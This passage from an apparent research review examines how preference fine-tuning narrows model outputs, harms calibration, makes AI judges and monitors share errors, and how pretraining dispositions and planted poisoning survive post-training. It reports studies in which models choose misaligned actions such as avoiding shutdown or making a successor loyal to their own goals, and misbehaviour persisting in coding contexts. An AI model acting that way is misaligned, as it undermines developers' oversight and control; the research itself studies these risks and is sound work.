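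They would then run RLHF at each β with several random seeds until the shares stopped changing, and run DPO on pairs labelled by the same reward model. The most informative prompts would be those where the mode with the higher mean reward also has the smaller spread of rewards, because forecasts from the means alone and from the full set of scores then differ on which mode survives. Some prompts should be kept out of training to measure how far the changes extend beyond the training prompts. To test whether the reward improves the forecast, they would compare it with two simple baselines, one predicting that nothing changes and the other that the most common mode takes over.

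If the forecasts held at large β and failed only at small β, the likely causes would be too few samples and the path that training takes. At large β the target is close to the reference model and easy to sample, so failure there would come from how training on one prompt affects the network's outputs on others, or from the network's inability to represent the target. If the forecasts failed only under DPO, that would suggest likelihood displacement.

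## Whether the losses matter for safety

Losing modes can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on which ones it loses. One view is that narrowing mainly makes a model safer, because harmful modes become rare and a stable default is easy to predict. Another is that training also suppresses modes that protect people, such as disagreement and honest doubt. The most pessimistic view is that harmful modes survive training and a well-behaved default makes them harder to notice.

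### The case for a narrow default

Pretraining text includes threats, scams and propaganda, and a base model can continue all of them. Post-training makes such text rare in ordinary use, which is one of its main purposes. A model is also easier to test when its answers vary less. If 99% of its answers to some kind of question are alike, a developer can learn most of what users will see by reading a few dozen samples.

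A few dozen samples can't rule out a rare harmful answer. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 cases a day in a million similar daily conversations. Narrowing the range of a model's answers also makes its mistakes uniform. If the reward favours agreeing with a false belief, the tuned model may agree with nearly everyone who holds it.

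A default can also hold in one context but not in another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that had learned to misbehave and were then trained on helpful, honest and harmless examples. Misbehaviour on standard tests fell as this training increased, but in a coding context it persisted even after the longest training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar finding by another team, whose model behaved safely in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. The case for a narrow default is therefore strongest for products with one narrow use, where the developer can test the contexts that matter.

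### Losing disagreement and doubt

In the advice and viewpoint studies, preference fine-tuning reduced constructive challenge and minority views. Both losses remove a check on bad decisions, since someone about to make a serious mistake may need an adviser who objects. A test that looks only for harmful answers doesn't detect either loss, because a single reassuring answer or majority opinion usually seems harmless.

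A model's uncertainty is easier to measure. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Many safeguards depend on calibration. For example, a company might let a model answer routine questions alone and send the ones it is unsure about to a person. This works only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

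OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is usually cited as early evidence that post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested many more models than earlier studies had, running more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

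Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by giving its top answers less probability. Pretraining should therefore remove any miscalibration that is easy for the network to correct. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but reward-based training does not. In one family derived from Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

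The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how a reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right on a large set of questions, and the more plausible one is right 60% of the time. A calibrated model gives that answer in 60% of its attempts. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 for the plausible answer and 0.4 for the other. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the plausible answer 92% of the time. This mode collapse slightly raises the share of attempts that are right, from 52% to 58%, but it is also overconfidence, because the plausible answer is still right only 60% of the time.

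The same kind of reward discourages a model from admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Kalai and colleagues, who point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. If benchmarks instead deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

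*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines confident errors, which it defines as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. In all five pairs of models compared, the tuned model made far more of these errors than its base model. Removing the chat format reduced the number but left it well above the base model's. The paper gives inconsistent counts for the same models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

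They also tested whether disagreement between repeated answers could identify mistakes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. The tuned models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so sampling them again was almost useless for detecting mistakes.

Not all post-training harms calibration, and further training can restore it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data, starting from a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning. SFT reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 3 percentage points, while GRPO and DPO made the model more confident. The SFT data covered the benchmark tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that calibration would return on unfamiliar questions.

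Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models became miscalibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering, often through underconfidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it reasoned, but its confidence in completed reasoning was the most useful of the methods compared. Developers who rely on a model's confidence therefore have to test it at the point where their product uses it.

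### Errors that different models share

Developers increasingly use language models to grade, monitor and train other models. Such checks work best when the two models make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are with

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

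The measure is zero when two models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracies would, a level called chance agreement. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models count as more alike if they favour the same wrong answer.

All nine models tested as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more when the two had made different mistakes.

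Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger collections. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random.

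Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that some questions are harder than others. Even independent models tend to fail on the hard ones, so their errors coincide more often than their accuracies suggest. When they reanalysed the leaderboard data and allowed for difficulty, most of the excess similarity disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this objection. They have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult, and the correction will remove the similarity it is supposed to measure. The cause of the similarity also matters little to someone relying on a panel of judges, because if all the judges miss an error, the panel fails whether or not the error was hard to see.

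Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied such panels with more recent models. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table shows results for the same 400 pairs of responses.

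| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

If the GPT, Claude and Grok judges had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting actually improved on the average judge by only about one point. The correlations among the leading models hardly changed after allowing for how difficult the small models found each pair, which partly answers the objection about difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with a panel of nine. The mixed panel's errors were far more independent than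 those of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but it was still slightly less accurate.

Whether post-training causes the similarity is much less clear. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, but they did not isolate the reason. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with GRPO, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. They used only about 200 training pairs and 100 steps, so the result is weak evidence about commercial training.

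The evidence is stronger for repeated samples from one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often separate runs of the same model made the same mistakes. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, the error correlation was 0.56 after SFT and 0.80 after DPO. Ten runs therefore carried the information of about 1.7 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.2 after it. Mode collapse within a model would produce this result, but the result doesn't show that DPO makes different companies' models alike. To test that, researchers would have to measure shared errors between several base models and then between their tuned versions.

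### What pretraining leaves behind

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide the most direct evidence on which dispositions survive post-training, because they controlled what their models read beforehand. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text. The main versions differed only in what this text contained about AI:

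- The baseline kept whatever the web data happened to contain.
- A filtered version left out documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the web text.
- Another version added invented documents in which AI systems misbehave, amounting to about 1% of the training text.
- The last added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

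The invented documents included news articles, research papers and stories. They covered situations from 2,671 of the researchers' 4,174 test questions, with thousands of documents for each. The researchers used the other 1,503 questions, which no document covered, to test whether the effect spread.

In each question, the model was told that it was an AI and given two possible actions. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action always had some practical advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

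All the models then went through the same post-training. SFT used 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and DPO used 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions about situations that the documents covered. Two rows are for additional models that received the extra text only in the last 9% of base-model training.

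| Text about AI | Before post-training | After, when told "You are an AI assistant" | After, when also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added late | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
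| Aligned AI added late | 6% | 20% | 14% |

Before post-training, the model trained throughout on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 36 percentage points less often than the baseline. After post-training, the gap was 22 to 29 points, depending on the system prompt, so 61% to 81% of it remained. On the questions that no invented documents covered, 58% to 87% of the gap remained.

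The effect of text about misaligned AI was less durable. When the researchers added it late, the model was 22 points worse than the baseline before post-training and 6 to 10 points worse afterwards, so 26% to 43% of the harm remained. When they added it throughout pretraining, the model ended up better than the baseline under every system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, but they have no firm explanation. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

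These results only partly support the worry about survival. The models still behaved differently after identical post-training, and a developer who looked only at the SFT and DPO data could not have predicted their behaviour. But the most durable difference was beneficial and showed up in an ordinary test of default behaviour. The experiment did not involve a hidden character that appeared only in special circumstances.

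The study also has limits that matter for larger models. It measured choices between two written options rather than conduct in real tasks, and its post-training did not include reinforcement learning. The invented documents closely resembled the test situations, and the benefit was much smaller when the researchers instead added ordinary fiction with admirable AI characters. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the best model became slightly worse after post-training. It may also explain why so much of the original difference survived.

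Other differences between the models, on tests of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, mostly vanished after post-training. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Pretraining data may still influence how far the effects of later bad training spread. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that greater exposure to misaligned responses in pretraining roughly doubled the spread to other areas on the hardest task, from 7% to 15%, but had little effect on the easiest.

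Deliberately planted behaviours follow the same mixed pattern. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that three of the four kinds they planted measurably outlasted SFT and DPO.

### Anchoring one character and serving many users

Persona drift can be dangerous, which is a reason to tie a model more firmly to the Assistant persona. But if this works by making every response more like the typical Assistant response, it could prevent useful variety as well as drift. The losses in advice and viewpoints are a reason to keep that variety, because a novelist, a grieving widow and a lawyer preparing for the other side's arguments need different things from the same model.

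The conflict is smaller if developers fix a model's conduct but let its manner vary. A model can be blunt with one user and gentle with another without lying to either. Two results suggest this separation is possible. Dierking and colleagues' recognition training restored steerability while mostly preserving the model's default. Tice and colleagues' added text greatly changed the base models' choices in high-stakes situations but barely affected their scores for broad personality traits such as extraversion and openness. However, those traits are a crude measure of range, and nobody checked whether the models could still write in as many voices or argue as many positions as before.

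Evidence also suggests that the separation will be imperfect. In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, habits spread between similar characters, so training the Assistant to be firm about one thing could make related characters firmer too. Costa and Vicente found that even harmless narrow training made a model play its roles less consistently. Using instructions to restore a model's range also has limits. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction tuning makes models worse at producing answers in requested proportions, though base models were unreliable too.

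Developers also have to choose what to anchor. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and tuned models on conflicts between a person's own preference and a cultural norm. Tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to allow the preference, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Neither direction is obviously safer. A firm anchor would give every user of a model the same answer, including those who would have preferred the other one.

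More range is not always better, because a model that will adopt any view or character on request will also adopt harmful ones. Developers therefore want high steerability for legitimate requests and low steerability for dangerous ones. An average over both kinds of request would not show whether they had achieved this.

### What default tests can't show

If a model disagrees constructively less often by default after fine-tuning, that doesn't show whether it can still disagree well when asked. Similarly, if it gives fewer deceptive answers, training may have weakened the tendency to deceive everywhere, or only in conversations that resemble the test. Tests of default behaviour measure what most users will see, which is important, but they can't show which behaviours the model has lost and which it still has.

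A fuller test would use the same prompts on the base model and after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage it would measure:

- how often each mode appears by default in short chats, long conversations and work as an agent, with enough samples to put a useful limit on rare harmful modes
- how well the model adopts a range of legitimate styles, views and advisory stances on request, with separate scores for faithfulness and quality
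- whether it can recognise a mode that it no longer produces, and whether its activations still represent that mode
- whether its confidence matches its accuracy, before and after it reasons
- how far its errors overlap with those of models from other developers
- how much these results change after a small, fixed amount of further training on harmless data

The last measurement is useful because models that look alike can respond differently to training, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found with the copies they studied.

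A model has to represent deception to recognise a scam, so finding the concept in its activations is not in itself a sign of danger. It would be more worrying if the representation became active while the model was answering honest questions, or if a slight increase in its strength changed the model's behaviour. Internal measurements should also control for chat format, which accounted for some of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues found.

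Testing only the base model or only the finished one would also give a misleading picture of how training works. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on added text about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base-model training did best before post-training, making misaligned choices on about 1% of questions. After post-training, it made such choices 14% of the time when told it was an AI assistant. The model trained on such text throughout pretraining went from 9% to 12%.
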